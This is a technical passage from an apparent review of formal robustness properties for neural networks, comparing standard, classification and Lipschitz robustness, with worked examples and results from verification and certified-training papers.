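The one unproved part of the calculation is the figure of 0.0730, which comes from a finite set of images, so an unseen image could produce a larger error. But the estimate never left the safe range in more than 1,000 minutes of simulated driving under attack. When Wang and colleagues raised the perturbation to 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

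### A loss that training can use

The remaining argument for standard robustness is that it has a loss function, given in the previous section, which can be used in training. Casadio and colleagues conclude that classification robustness has none. Training follows the slope of a loss, and the predicted class has no useful slope. As the probability of a 7 falls from 60% to 51%, the class stays the same, and it changes abruptly once another class becomes more probable.

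This argument is weaker than the others. A network can be trained for classification robustness even though the predicted class has no slope and so can't be trained on directly. For example, the predicted class is 7 when no other score exceeds the score for 7. If another score does exceed it, the difference between the two is a loss with a usable slope.

### Can a rise from 51% to 91% be right?

A perturbation might close a gap in a pen stroke and turn an ambiguous digit into a clear 7. The network should then become more confident, but standard robustness would penalize the increase. Casadio and colleagues describe the perturbation as noise and the increase as erroneous, which doesn't answer this objection because it assumes that the perturbation carried no information. They also write that a small perturbation should ideally change the class of some uncertain images, and if a perturbation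 can justify a new class, it can also justify more confidence in the original one.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much the correct answer changes within the ball. Suppose a perfect network reports the share of careful readers who see a 7 in an image, and 51 out of 100 see a 7 in the original. If, for every image in the ball, between 41 and 61 readers would see a 7, the perfect network satisfies standard robustness with δ = 0.1, and a network whose output rises to 91% is wrong. If 91 readers would see a 7 in one of those images, the perfect network violates the property.

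Casadio and colleagues say that standard robustness makes no assumptions about how the training data are distributed. It doesn't assume that inputs lie far from a class boundary. However, it is desirable only if the correct output at every point in the ball is within δ of the correct output at x̂. For ambiguous images, this condition is easier to defend than the assumption that the class never changes. When the condition fails, one can shrink ε or raise δ.

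### The cost of a second parameter

Casadio and colleagues concede that δ makes standard robustness harder to interpret. They rate the interpretability of classification robustness, which needs only ε, as high. They rate standard robustness as medium because someone also has to decide how much output change is acceptable.

Katz and colleagues call the choice of input bound and output tolerance an open problem. When they tested one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks at five inputs, with an input bound of 0.018, whether the property held depended on the tolerance. It held at three of the inputs with a tolerance of 0.01, at four with 0.02 and at all five with 0.03. These results do not establish which tolerance is safe for an aircraft.

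In the cruise-control case, by contrast, the tolerance of 0.067 follows from the distance error that the controller can absorb. The objection is therefore weakest when the output is a physical quantity with a known use, and much stronger for the raw scores of an image classifier, where a tolerance such as δ = 10 is not derived from anything comparable.

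## The case for requiring an unchanged decision

Classification robustness requires every input in the ε-ball to receive the right class. Casadio and colleagues write it as

CR(ε, x̂): for all x, if |x − x̂| ≤ ε then arg max f(x) = y

where arg max picks the class with the highest score and y is the true label of x̂. Other papers use the class that the network predicts at x̂ in place of y. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, for instance, require the score of the predicted class to exceed every other score throughout the ball. The two versions agree wherever the network classifies x̂ correctly. Where it doesn't, the version with the true label fails at x̂ itself, while the other can still hold, with the same wrong class everywhere in the ball.

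Strong classification robustness sets a threshold for the true class instead of comparing it with the others:

SCR(ε, η, x̂): for all x, if |x − x̂| ≤ ε then f(x)ᵧ > η

Here f(x)ᵧ is the output for the true class. Casadio and colleagues took this version from DL2, a system that turns logical constraints into training losses. DL2 used η = 0.52.

The strong form implies the plain one if the outputs are probabilities and η is above 0.5, because a class with more than half the probability must rank first. At exactly 0.5, a tie is possible only if a probability equal to η counts as passing. The implication fails with η = 0.4. If the true class has a probability of 0.42 and two others have 0.45 and 0.13, the threshold is met but the network picks the wrong class. The argument also fails for raw scores, since a score of 0.6 exceeds a threshold of 0.52 even when another class scores 90. This matters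 for Casadio and colleagues' experiments, where the networks return clamped scores and η is 0.52.

### Reasons to care about the class alone

Many systems use only the predicted class. The ACAS Xu networks return five numbers, and the pilot's advisory is the one with the lowest number. If a perturbation shifts all five but leaves the same one lowest, the advice doesn't change. The competition report by Ladner and colleagues also includes safeNLP, a benchmark built on two small sentence classifiers, one for users who ask a chatbot whether it is human and one for medical queries that might lead a chatbot to give harmful advice. Such classifiers can act as filters for a larger language system, and a filter either lets a sentence through or stops it. Casadio and Komendantskaya, two of safeNLP's contributors, also co-wrote the paper that recommends avoiding classification robustness.

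Using the true label also penalises a network with constant output. Such a network has standard robustness everywhere but classification robustness only around inputs of one class. The share of test inputs with proven classification robustness therefore measures both accuracy and stability, and researchers report it as certified accuracy. One image classifier in the competition report has a standard accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% for perturbations of up to 2/255. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the images, so part of the gap may be due to the verifier rather than the network.

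Requiring an unchanged decision also avoids having to choose an output tolerance δ, and the scale of the scores doesn't matter. Multiplying every score by ten changes no decision, but it raises the smallest valid δ tenfold. Two networks with very different score ranges can therefore be compared on certified accuracy, whereas comparing them at δ = 10 would mean little.

Most verification work on classifiers requires an unchanged decision, as Flinkow and colleagues note. In roughly two thirds of the 3,373 problems in the main track of the 2026 competition, the verifier must check whether a classifier keeps to a fixed class. These problems come from eleven of the 24 benchmark sets, with 1,080 from safeNLP alone. Four other sets, with 337 problems in total, mostly concern whether a numerical output, such as a predicted distance or a component's remaining life, stays within a range. The choice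 of property largely follows the type of output. This is some evidence that people who use classifiers want stable classes, but convenience also affects the choice. An unchanged class is a set of linear inequalities between scores, which verifiers handle well, while a condition on probabilities involves exponentials.

### Is the switch at 51% a false alarm?

Suppose a machine sorts letters by postcode, and noise lowers the probability that a digit is a 7 from 51% to 49%. The letter then goes to a different town. Supporters of requiring an unchanged decision argue that the network should fail classification robustness here, because the destination depends on noise and the letter goes to a different town however small the change in probability. The right remedy may be to have a person read the postcode rather than to retrain the network, but this doesn't affect the argument that the network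 should fail.

This defence supports classification robustness as a test of individual inputs, but not as a requirement for all inputs, because an accurate classifier has to change its decision somewhere between a clear 7 and a clear 9. Defenders therefore have to restrict the requirement to inputs whose label is clear, and it then matters how common unclear inputs are in a test set.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), checked counterexamples to classification robustness for false alarms. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on networks for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) to collect counterexamples, then used a panel of other networks to label each perturbed image. They counted a counterexample as a false alarm if at least three of nine digit classifiers, or at least four of thirteen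 photograph classifiers, agreed with the new class.

By this test, 190 of 3,320 counterexamples for digits (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 for photographs (3.4%) were false alarms. The paper's headline rates, 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for photographs, match its counts for one network in each group. When the researchers also checked the panel's verdicts for those two networks by eye, false alarms rose to 79 of 695 for digits (about 11%) and 35 of 615 for photographs (about 6%).

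They also tried a remedy that needs no δ, which was to accept any label that the panel gave the original image, such as either 1 or 7 for an ambiguous digit. On the same digit network, false alarms fell from 79 to 22, but the number of images with a counterexample only fell from 695 to 682. By these counts, more than half of the images that had produced false alarms also had a genuine error in the same ball, which the verifier found once the ambiguous label was allowed. So the false alarms that Casadio and colleagues describe do occur, but on this network they rarely changed the verdict on an image. The study doesn't count missed faults, where the class stays the same but the confidence changes sharply.

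### Neither property implies the other

The small network from the definition section keeps its class throughout the ball but fails standard robustness with δ = 0.3, so an unchanged class doesn't guarantee that the change in output stays within δ. Choosing a larger δ doesn't solve this in general, because multiplying both outputs by 1,000 raises the smallest valid δ from 0.4 to 400 without changing the class anywhere in the ball.

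For the other direction, suppose we subtract 0.9 from the second output, which changes the outputs at x̂ from (1, 2) to (1, 1.1). Standard robustness with δ = 0.4 still holds, because the 0.9 cancels when we subtract f(x̂) from f(x). But at the input (1.1, 0.1) the outputs are (1.4, 1.3), so the first class wins. The decision changes even though the output moves no further than before, because the second class led by only 0.1 at x̂.

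Casadio and colleagues conclude that strong classification robustness and standard robustness are also unrelated. This is right if η and δ are chosen independently, but the two properties are connected when the outputs are probabilities. As with a low adversarial loss, if the true class's probability stays above η, no probability can move by 1 − η or more. With η = 0.95, this gives standard robustness with δ = 0.05 under L∞, but with η = 0.52 it gives only δ = 0.48, which rules out very little. Conversely, standard robustness with tolerance δ implies strong classification robustness whenever the true class's probability at x̂ exceeds η + δ.

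### How large a lead is enough

A similar condition links standard robustness to an unchanged class. Call the gap between the highest score at x̂ and the second highest the lead. If the output distance is L∞, no score moves by more than δ. In the worst case the top score falls by δ and a rival rises by δ, so the lead shrinks by 2δ. Standard robustness therefore preserves the class if

lead at x̂ > 2δ

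The other output distances require a smaller multiple of δ, because they limit the two movements jointly. If the top score falls by a and the rival score rises by b, the lead shrinks by a + b. Under L1, a + b is at most δ. Under L2, √(a² + b²) is at most δ, so a + b is at most √2·δ, which it reaches when a and b are equal.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves the L2 rule for networks whose output changes by at most a constant times the input change, with that product replacing δ. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same factor of √2. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022) uses a factor of 2 for all these distances, which is always safe but requires a larger lead than necessary under L1 and L2.

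In the original example network, the lead at x̂ is 2 − 1 = 1. The table shows the result of applying each rule with the smallest valid tolerance for ε = 0.1.

| Output distance | Smallest valid δ | Rule | Lead must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.4 | 2δ | 0.8 |
| L2 | 0.447 | √2·δ | 0.632 |
| L1 | 0.6 | δ | 0.6 |

All three rules prove that the class cannot change. The altered network, with a lead of 0.1, fails all three.

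The rule is sufficient but not necessary. For this network, the simple verifier from the earlier sections could only prove δ = 0.6 under L∞, which requires a lead above 1.2, so its proof doesn't establish that the class is safe. Even the exact δ of 0.4 only guarantees that a lead of 0.2 remains, when the true minimum is 0.6. The rule allows for the two outputs moving in opposite directions, but in this network both rise with x₁. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this overestimate by bounding the difference between two scores directly. In the example that difference is x₁ − 3x₂, which changes by at most 0.4, rather than the 0.8 the rule allows for.

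The rule applies to probabilities as well as scores, and the leading class doesn't need a majority. With δ = 0.1, a class at 45% stays in the lead if no other class exceeds 24%.

### Properties that use both class and confidence

Afzal and colleagues define several properties that lie between standard robustness, which is close to their "smoothness", and the requirement that the decision stay unchanged. Here, c is the class predicted at x̂, and conf is the softmax probability in per cent.

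Relaxed robustness, like *RoMA*, ignores a change of class if the network has little confidence in the new one:

for all x in the ball: class(x) = c, or conf of class(x) < τ

In one example, a network classifies a photograph as a horse with 86% confidence. A perturbation of at most 16/255 changes the classification to deer, but with only 24% confidence. With τ = 80, this is not a counterexample.

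Strong robustness is stricter than an unchanged class, and applies only if the network starts out confident:

if conf of c at x̂ ≥ τ₁, then for all x in the ball: class(x) = c and conf of c at x > τ₂

It catches the case where the network's confidence in "ship" falls from 96% to 22% but the predicted class doesn't change. τ₂ can safely be below 50, unlike η in strong classification robustness, because the formula separately requires an unchanged class.

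Top-k robustness requires the set of the k highest-scoring classes to stay the same:

for all x in the ball: Tₖ(x) = Tₖ(x̂)

Top-k robustness requires the set of the k highest-scoring classes to stay the same. With k = 1, this means the predicted class is unchanged. With k = 2, a 7 may become a 9 if those were already the two leading classes. But top-2 robustness can fail even when the predicted class is unchanged, for example if the 7 stays first and a 1 replaces the 9 in second place. A relaxed version requires the sets to match only for some k up to a limit K, so an unchanged class always satisfies it. A third version, top-k affinity, also requires the matching set to lie within a group of classes that the user considers similar, such as cars and trucks.

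### Making confidence linear

Verifiers work best with linear inequalities, and softmax is not linear. Afzal and colleagues therefore replace each condition on confidence with a condition on the lead. Let s be the score of the class in question, s′ the highest score among the other classes, and m the number of classes. To prove that the confidence is below b per cent, they require

s < s′ + g, where g = ln(b / (100 − b))

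This is sound because the softmax denominator adds up the exponentials of all the scores. Dropping all but the two largest terms can only raise the confidence, and even then it stays below b. If the inequality fails, the confidence is at least

100 / (1 + (m − 1)e^(−g))

With two classes, the lowest true confidence that the approximation allows is b, so the approximation is exact. With more classes, a proof of relaxed robustness is still valid, but a reported counterexample might have a true confidence below b. For ten classes and b = 80%, it could be as low as 31%.

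Proving that the confidence is above b requires showing that the score exceeds s′ by more than ln((m − 1)b / (100 − b)), which covers the worst case, where all the rivals tie. If the score doesn't exceed s′ by that much, the confidence is at most 100 / (1 + (100/b − 1)/(m − 1)). With ten classes and b = 30, this limit is 79%, so a counterexample reported as lowering the confidence below 30% could in principle leave it at 79%. Running the network on the counterexample and computing the softmax gives the actual confidence.

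The resulting conditions mix "and" with "or", which many verifiers handle badly. Afzal and colleagues build the conditions into the network as extra layers, so that the verifier only has to check one number. Two conditions A ≤ 0 and B ≤ 0 both hold exactly when

ReLU(A) + ReLU(B) = 0

Zero means true for "and", but a positive number has to mean true for "or", since a sum of ReLUs is positive as soon as one term is. To pass a result from one to the other, the extra layers subtract it from a small constant, which turns a zero into a positive number. This step also treats a very small violation as none, an error that the researchers control with a parameter set to 0.0001. They prove that the encoding is sound, and saw no counterexample that was wrong because of it. The number of extra neurons grows only in proportion to the length of the condition, whereas rewriting the condition as a plain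 list of alternatives can make it exponentially longer.

### Results on 8,870 benchmarks

Each of the 8,870 benchmarks pairs a network with a property. The networks range from 512 ReLUs to 138 million parameters. On the digit networks, the verifier Marabou timed out less often with the extra layers than with the conditions written directly as constraints, and α,β-CROWN did even better.

On most data, relaxed robustness behaved as expected, with a higher τ giving more proofs and fewer counterexamples. For the traffic-sign networks, however, 42 of 45 benchmarks had a counterexample and 3 timed out at every τ up to 98. In one case, a network classified an altered 80 km/h speed-limit sign as a 120 km/h sign with 99.99% confidence. With 43 classes, the approximation guarantees only 54% confidence for a counterexample at τ = 98, but the two counterexamples shown in the paper have 99.99% and 98.19%.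 Ambiguity in the images does not excuse errors made with such high confidence.

The smoothness results need more caution. Almost 99% of the digit and traffic-sign benchmarks failed smoothness. This is unsurprising for traffic signs, given how confidently those networks switch class. But the digit networks have low confidence even when they are correct, about 23% in two of the paper's examples. If confidence may rise by at most 25 points from there, it must stay below 48%. The linear condition for this requires the class *not* to have the highest score, so it fails even at the unperturbed input x̂. The near-total failure of the digit networks may therefore be due in large part to the approximation.

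Top-k robustness does not use softmax, so this problem does not affect its results. The table gives the percentages for k = 2 and K = 2.

| Data | Property | Counterexample | Proved | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | same class | 20.0 | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| Digits | same top two | 23.4 | 68.1 | 8.5 |
| Digits | relaxed top two | 10.0 | 82.2 | 7.8 |
| Photographs | same class | 14.4 | 72.1 | 13.4 |
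| Photographs | same top two | 13.5 | 45.2 | 41.3 |
| Photographs | relaxed top two | 9.2 | 51.5 | 39.3 |

On digits, the relaxed property has half as many counterexamples as the plain one, which requires an unchanged class. On photographs, the share of images with a proof drops from 72.1% for the plain property to 51.5% for the relaxed one, even though every image that satisfies the plain property also satisfies the relaxed one. The drop occurs because the relaxed condition is more complicated, so it makes sense to try the plain property first and the relaxed one only where that fails.

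### Falls and rises in confidence

Strong robustness and smoothness both limit a loss of confidence, but they differ in which other changes they allow. The table compares the properties on single perturbations, with τ = 80 for relaxed robustness, τ₁ = 57.5 and τ₂ = 30 for strong robustness (values from the experiments), and a two-sided bound of 25 points on the confidence in the original class. The first three rows are examples from Afzal and colleagues, and the others are hypothetical.

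| Perturbation | Same class | Relaxed | Strong | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse at 86% becomes deer at 24% | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| ship falls from 96% to 22% | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| 80 km/h sign at 100% becomes 120 km/h at 99.99% | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| 90% falls to 60%, same class | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| 60% rises to 95%, same class | passes | passes | passes | fails |
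| 58% falls to 40%, another class has 45% | fails | passes | fails | passes |

The fall from 90% to 60% satisfies strong robustness because τ₂ sets a minimum confidence and doesn't limit the size of the fall. One can limit it by keeping only the lower half of the two-sided bound, which requires the confidence in c to fall by less than τ from its value at x̂. This would rule out the fall to 60% but still allow the rise to 95%.

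For confident inputs, one-sided and two-sided bounds work equally well. A class at 96% can rise by at most 4 points, so a 25-point limit on rises has no effect. For uncertain inputs, the choice matters if the system refers low-confidence cases to a person. A false rise in confidence is then dangerous because it cancels the referral, and only the two-sided bound prevents that. A system that acts on the top class whatever its confidence needs no limit on rises.

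## The case for limiting the rate of change

Every property so far makes the same demand of all inputs in the ball. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, standard robustness lets the output move by 0.4 when the input moves by 0.1, and also when the input moves by 0.0001. Lipschitz robustness ties the allowance to the size of the perturbation:

LR(ε, L, x̂): for all x, if |x − x̂| ≤ ε then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L|x − x̂|

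With L = 4, the output may still move by 0.4 at the edge of the ball, but only by 0.0004 when the input moves by 0.0001. Casadio and colleagues consider this limit on the rate of change the most desirable of the properties they compare, and also the hardest to interpret.

The idea of limiting a network's rate of change is as old as the study of adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a bounded rate of change, recounts how Szegedy and co-authors explained such examples. They calculated upper limits on how much each layer of a network could amplify a perturbation, and found that these limits were very large.

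### From a rate to a tolerance

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. If LR(ε, L, x̂) holds and x lies in the ball, then

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L|x − x̂| ≤ Lε

so SR(ε, εL, x̂) holds. The same argument works for any smaller radius r and proves SR(r, rL, x̂). Conversely, if SR(r, rL, x̂) holds for every r up to ε, then setting r to the distance of any given input gives back the Lipschitz inequality. Lipschitz robustness is therefore a whole family of standard robustness properties, one for each radius. The smallest valid tolerance δ\*(r) has to stay on or below the line Lr all the way from 0 to ε, whereas a single standard robustness property only requires that δ\*(ε) be at most δ. In the worked example, δ\*(r) = 4r for every r up to 0.5, so the network satisfies LR(0.5, 4, x̂).

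The smaller tolerances seem unnecessary for a single use of a network with a well-justified δ. If an output change of 0.4 is harmless, it is harmless however small the perturbation that caused it. In the cruise-control example, the controller can absorb the same distance error whatever caused it.

Standard robustness can be too weak when outputs are fed back as inputs. Suppose x̂ is a fixed point, f(x̂) = x̂, and LR holds there with ε = 0.1 and L = 0.5. Each pass at least halves the distance from x̂, so a disturbance of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.003 or less after five passes. SR(0.1, 0.05, x̂) gives the same bound after the first pass, but after that it guarantees only that the distance stays within 0.05, so the output could remain that far from x̂ forever. Brau and colleagues describe a practical case in audio engineering, where networks stand in for parts of an analogue circuit and the calculation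 converges only if each pass brings inputs closer together.

Limiting the rate of change also helps when nobody knows how large the perturbations will be, because a single value of L sets a separate tolerance for each radius up to ε.

### Where the converse fails

Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness. The function √|x| satisfies SR(1, 1) at 0, because it never exceeds 1 when |x| is at most 1. Lipschitz robustness at 0 would also require √|x| ≤ L|x| for some constant L, but this fails whenever 0 < |x| < 1/L². With L = 100, for example, the input 0.00001 gives an output of about 0.0032, and the Lipschitz bound allows only 0.001. A larger L shrinks the range of inputs that violate the bound but never eliminates it, so no L works.

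No ReLU network behaves like this. The nearest equivalent is a steep ramp:

f(x) = ReLU(kx) − ReLU(kx − 1)

For each k ≥ 1, the function that is 0 up to x = 0, rises with slope k, and stays at 1 from x = 1/k onwards satisfies SR(1, 1) at 0. Its output rises by 1 as the input moves from 0 to 1/k, so L must be at least k, and L = k is enough.

Every ReLU network satisfies Lipschitz robustness for some finite L, because a weighted sum multiplies distances by at most a fixed factor and ReLU never increases them. Casadio and colleagues write that some models with standard robustness do not satisfy Lipschitz robustness for any L, because one can always bring x close enough to x̂ to violate the inequality. This is true of functions in general, as √|x| proves, but not of ReLU networks. On the slope of the ramp, for example, halving x also halves the output, so the ratio stays at k. The networks in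 their experiments add only a clamp on the scores, which doesn't increase distances either. However, for any L fixed in advance, some ReLU network satisfies SR(1, 1) but not LR(1, L). That network still satisfies Lipschitz robustness for a larger L, which may be too large to be useful.

The attention layer, which language models use to combine information from different parts of a text, is the exception among common designs. Brau and colleagues explain that its rate of change has no limit over all possible inputs. The rate is still finite within a ball of fixed size, because attention is a smooth function.

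The converse also holds if no ReLU crosses its bend inside the ball, because the network is then linear there, apart from a constant. Moving x straight outwards from x̂ therefore scales the input and output changes by the same factor. At the edge of the ball, the input change is ε and the output change is at most δ, so SR(ε, δ, x̂) implies LR(ε, δ/ε, x̂).

### Three conditions with similar names

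Papers use "Lipschitz" for at least three conditions:

- Lipschitz robustness compares each input in the ball with x̂.
- Lipschitz continuity inside the ball compares every pair of inputs in the ball with each other.
- Global Lipschitz continuity compares every pair of inputs anywhere.

Global Lipschitz continuity implies Lipschitz continuity inside the ball, which implies Lipschitz robustness, all with the same L. The reverse implications fail. Wurm's example is the function from the definition section that returns x for rational x and 0 otherwise. It satisfies LR(ε, 1, 0) for every ε, but it is not Lipschitz continuous in any ball around 0 because it has jumps there.

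ReLU networks can't jump, but the three values of L can still be far apart. Take x̂ = 0 and a ramp that starts away from x̂:

g(x) = ReLU(100x − 50) − ReLU(100x − 51)

The output is 0 up to x = 0.5 and 1 from x = 0.51.

| Condition | Smallest L for ε = 1 | Smallest L for ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz robustness at 0 | 1.96 | 0 |
| Lipschitz continuity in the ball | 100 | 0 |
| Global Lipschitz continuity | 100 | 100 |

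The difference matters when someone converts a published constant into a tolerance. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines the constant over all pairs of points in a region, and derives from it that the output stays within Lε of its value at the centre. For g with ε = 1, this gives a tolerance of 100, although the output never moves by more than 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), which presents a method for estimating tight local constants, also defines them over all pairs in the ball. Such constants are always safe for standard robustness, but they can be much larger than necessary.

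Wurm notes that requiring Lipschitz robustness around *every* input is the same as requiring global Lipschitz continuity, whatever the value of ε. For example, if two inputs are a distance of 1 apart and ε = 0.1, ten steps of 0.1 lead from one to the other. Each step changes the output by at most 0.1L, so the total change is at most L.

### Multiplying layer bounds

Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a bound on L for the whole network. If the first layer at most doubles distances and the second at most triples them, the two together multiply distances by at most six.

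Under L∞, the factor for a weighted sum is the largest sum of the absolute weights in any row. In the worked network, the first layer forms x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, so its factor is 1 + 1 = 2. The second forms 2h₁ − h₂ and h₁ + h₂, so its factor is 2 + 1 = 3. ReLU has a factor of 1. The product of these factors is 6, which proves standard robustness with δ = 0.6 for ε = 0.1. The true local value is 4, which gives δ = 0.4.

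The product is too high because the two layers cannot reach their worst cases together. For the first output to rise by 0.6, h₁ would have to rise by 0.2 while h₂ fell by 0.2. But h₁ rises by 0.2 only if x₁ rises by 0.1, and h₂ falls by 0.2 only if x₁ falls by 0.1. The simple verifier also gave 0.6 because it too did not account for the connection between h₁ and h₂.

Each of the two ReLUs can be on or off, and in all four combinations the network's true rate of change is at most 4. The gap therefore isn't caused by the product covering all inputs rather than just the ball.

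For large networks the gap can be much wider, and Brau and colleagues call the product "overly pessimistic" for networks with ordinary training. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes that finding the exact constant is NP-hard in general, so the running time of every known method can grow extremely fast with network size. Checking a given L is also hard, though Wurm proves that for ReLU networks under L∞ it is in the same complexity class as checking standard robustness. A compromise is to analyse the layers jointly but approximately. *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter* (2024) does this with semidefinite programming, an optimisation method that gives much less conservative estimates.

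### Building networks for which the product is tight

The other solution is to design the network so that the product of the layers' bounds is close to the network's true rate of change. In the worked example, if we measure both inputs and outputs in L2, the first layer stretches every change by exactly √2 and the second by at most 2.303. The product, 3.257, is also the true rate around x̂, because the first layer stretches all changes equally, including those it passes on in the direction to which the second layer is most sensitive.

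A weighted sum that leaves every length unchanged is called orthogonal. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build their networks from orthogonal layers, with shifts of the image in place of the usual filters. Instead of ReLU, which can reduce changes to zero, they take the absolute value of some of the numbers and leave the rest unchanged. Every layer has a factor of at most 1, so the network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning its scores never move further than its input.

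A 1-Lipschitz network satisfies SR(ε, ε, x̂) in L2 for every ε and every x̂, so no verifier is needed. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½ in L2, correcting the value of 1 in earlier papers. If softmax turns the scores into probabilities without rescaling them first, the probabilities therefore move by at most ε/2.

Whether the class stays the same depends on the lead of the top score. By the L2 rule from the previous section, the class is safe within a radius of

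lead at x̂ / (√2·L)

and computing this takes a single run of the network. In the worked example the lead is 1, so the guaranteed radius is 0.217. The nearest input with a different class is 0.316 away.

### How tight and accurate these networks are

Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one photograph from CIFAR-10. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a lead of 10.2, but a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.07 can erase it. A 1-Lipschitz network's decision is guaranteed not to change for perturbations up to about 0.24. A large lead therefore does not indicate robustness unless L is known.

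The results in *LipNeXt* show what such guarantees cost in accuracy. ImageNet is a much harder set of photographs, with 1,000 classes.

| Data | Parameters | L2 radius | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

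The networks in all four rows satisfy standard robustness with δ = ε around every image. Certified accuracy is below 100% because some images are misclassified and others have too small a lead. At a radius of 36/255, the lead must exceed 0.2. The two ImageNet rows are for separately trained networks, and aiming for the larger radius lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points.

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and an L2 change of 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each by about two thirds of a brightness level, on a scale of 256 levels. Still, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks Lipschitz networks among the two leading approaches for L2 guarantees. The other is randomized smoothing, which has to run the network on many copies of the input with random noise added and then take a vote. Its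 guarantees hold only with high probability.

Training on more data can raise certified accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network in the table also learned from artificially generated images, which Brau and colleagues report have raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points. They also cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set gained about 5 points, so each further gain of that size needs another doubling. They know of no transformer, the attention-based design behind language models, with guarantees at comparable radii.

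*LiST* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the constraint itself, which often keeps a network from producing the large leads that certification needs. For any L, two inputs with very different outputs must be at least a certain distance apart. If the right outputs for two inputs differ by 1 and the inputs are 0.1 apart, no network with L below 10 can get both exactly right. Standard robustness with δ = 1 still allows a network to get both right.

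The guarantee also depends on a correct value for L. Many programs estimate a layer's factor by a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite a test in which the software for *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

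### Does L relate two unrelated units?

Casadio and colleagues object that using L requires people to compare distances between inputs with distances between outputs. They ask what it would mean for the change in a digit classifier's probabilities to be at most twice the change in the image. Each distance makes sense on its own, but they argue that in most domains nothing connects the two.

The bound L depends on arbitrary choices such as the scale of the inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, an L of 10 becomes 0.039, even though the network behaves the same. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a first layer that rescales the inputs multiplies the bound for the rest of the network by its scaling factor, so a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the rescaled inputs may not be 1-Lipschitz in the original ones.

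Standard robustness with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1 also allows the output to change by ten times as much as the input at the edge of the ball. Lipschitz robustness with L = 10 applies the same limit closer to the centre as well, and this added requirement needs a justification. The ratio is easy to misjudge when δ and L have the same value. Casadio and colleagues use δ = 10 for standard robustness and L = 10 for Lipschitz robustness, both with ε = 0.1, but L = 10 implies δ = 1, which is ten times as strict.

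The objection is weaker where the input and output units are both meaningful. For text, Brau and colleagues describe a method that measures input changes in edits, so L limits how far the scores move per edit. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring distances between the properties that matter rather than between the raw data. One of its examples is a detector that counts occurrences of a malicious pattern in a file and reports the count in bands of ten. Changing a few bytes should move the result by a proportionate number of bands, and reordering the bytes should not move it.

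The case is clearest in control, because engineers already reason about the ratio of output change to input change. *APECS* (2025), a design for controllers that adapt to the person using them, lists a Lipschitz bound on the control signal with respect to human input as a desired property. The bound limits how sharply a machine can respond to a slight movement of the user's hand. The paper also shows that the controller's Lipschitz constant differs from the network's because the signal passes through further nonlinear steps, so engineers have to derive the bound for the whole chain.

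Physical units are not always enough to justify a single L, because one input may combine quantities with different units. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* rescales all inputs to lie between 0 and 1 to balance perturbations. The pitch angle originally runs from −0.93 to −0.07 and the horizontal position from 0.48 to 41.7, so a rescaled perturbation of 0.01 means 0.0086 in pitch or 0.41 in position. A single L treats the two as equally important. Separate rates for each input avoid this. In the worked network, the first output moves by at most the change in x₁ plus three times the change in x₂, and each rate can have its own unit and justification.

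## Choosing the output distance and the tolerance

Standard robustness depends on being able to choose an output distance and a tolerable change δ measured in that distance. For a classifier, it is not even obvious which numbers to measure.

### Scores and probabilities

Adding 50 to every score of a classifier moves the output by 50 in L∞ but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of softmax by e⁵⁰. The same effect occurs on a smaller scale in the worked example, where the ball is centred at x̂ = (1, 0) and ε = 0.1.

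| Input | Scores | L∞ change in scores | Probability of second class | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.731 | 0 |
| (1.1, 0.1) | (1.4, 2.2) | 0.4 | 0.690 | −0.041 |
| (0.9, −0.1) | (0.6, 1.8) | 0.4 | 0.769 | +0.037 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (1.2, 1.8) | 0.2 | 0.646 | −0.085 |
| (1.1, −0.1) | (0.8, 2.2) | 0.2 | 0.802 | +0.071 |

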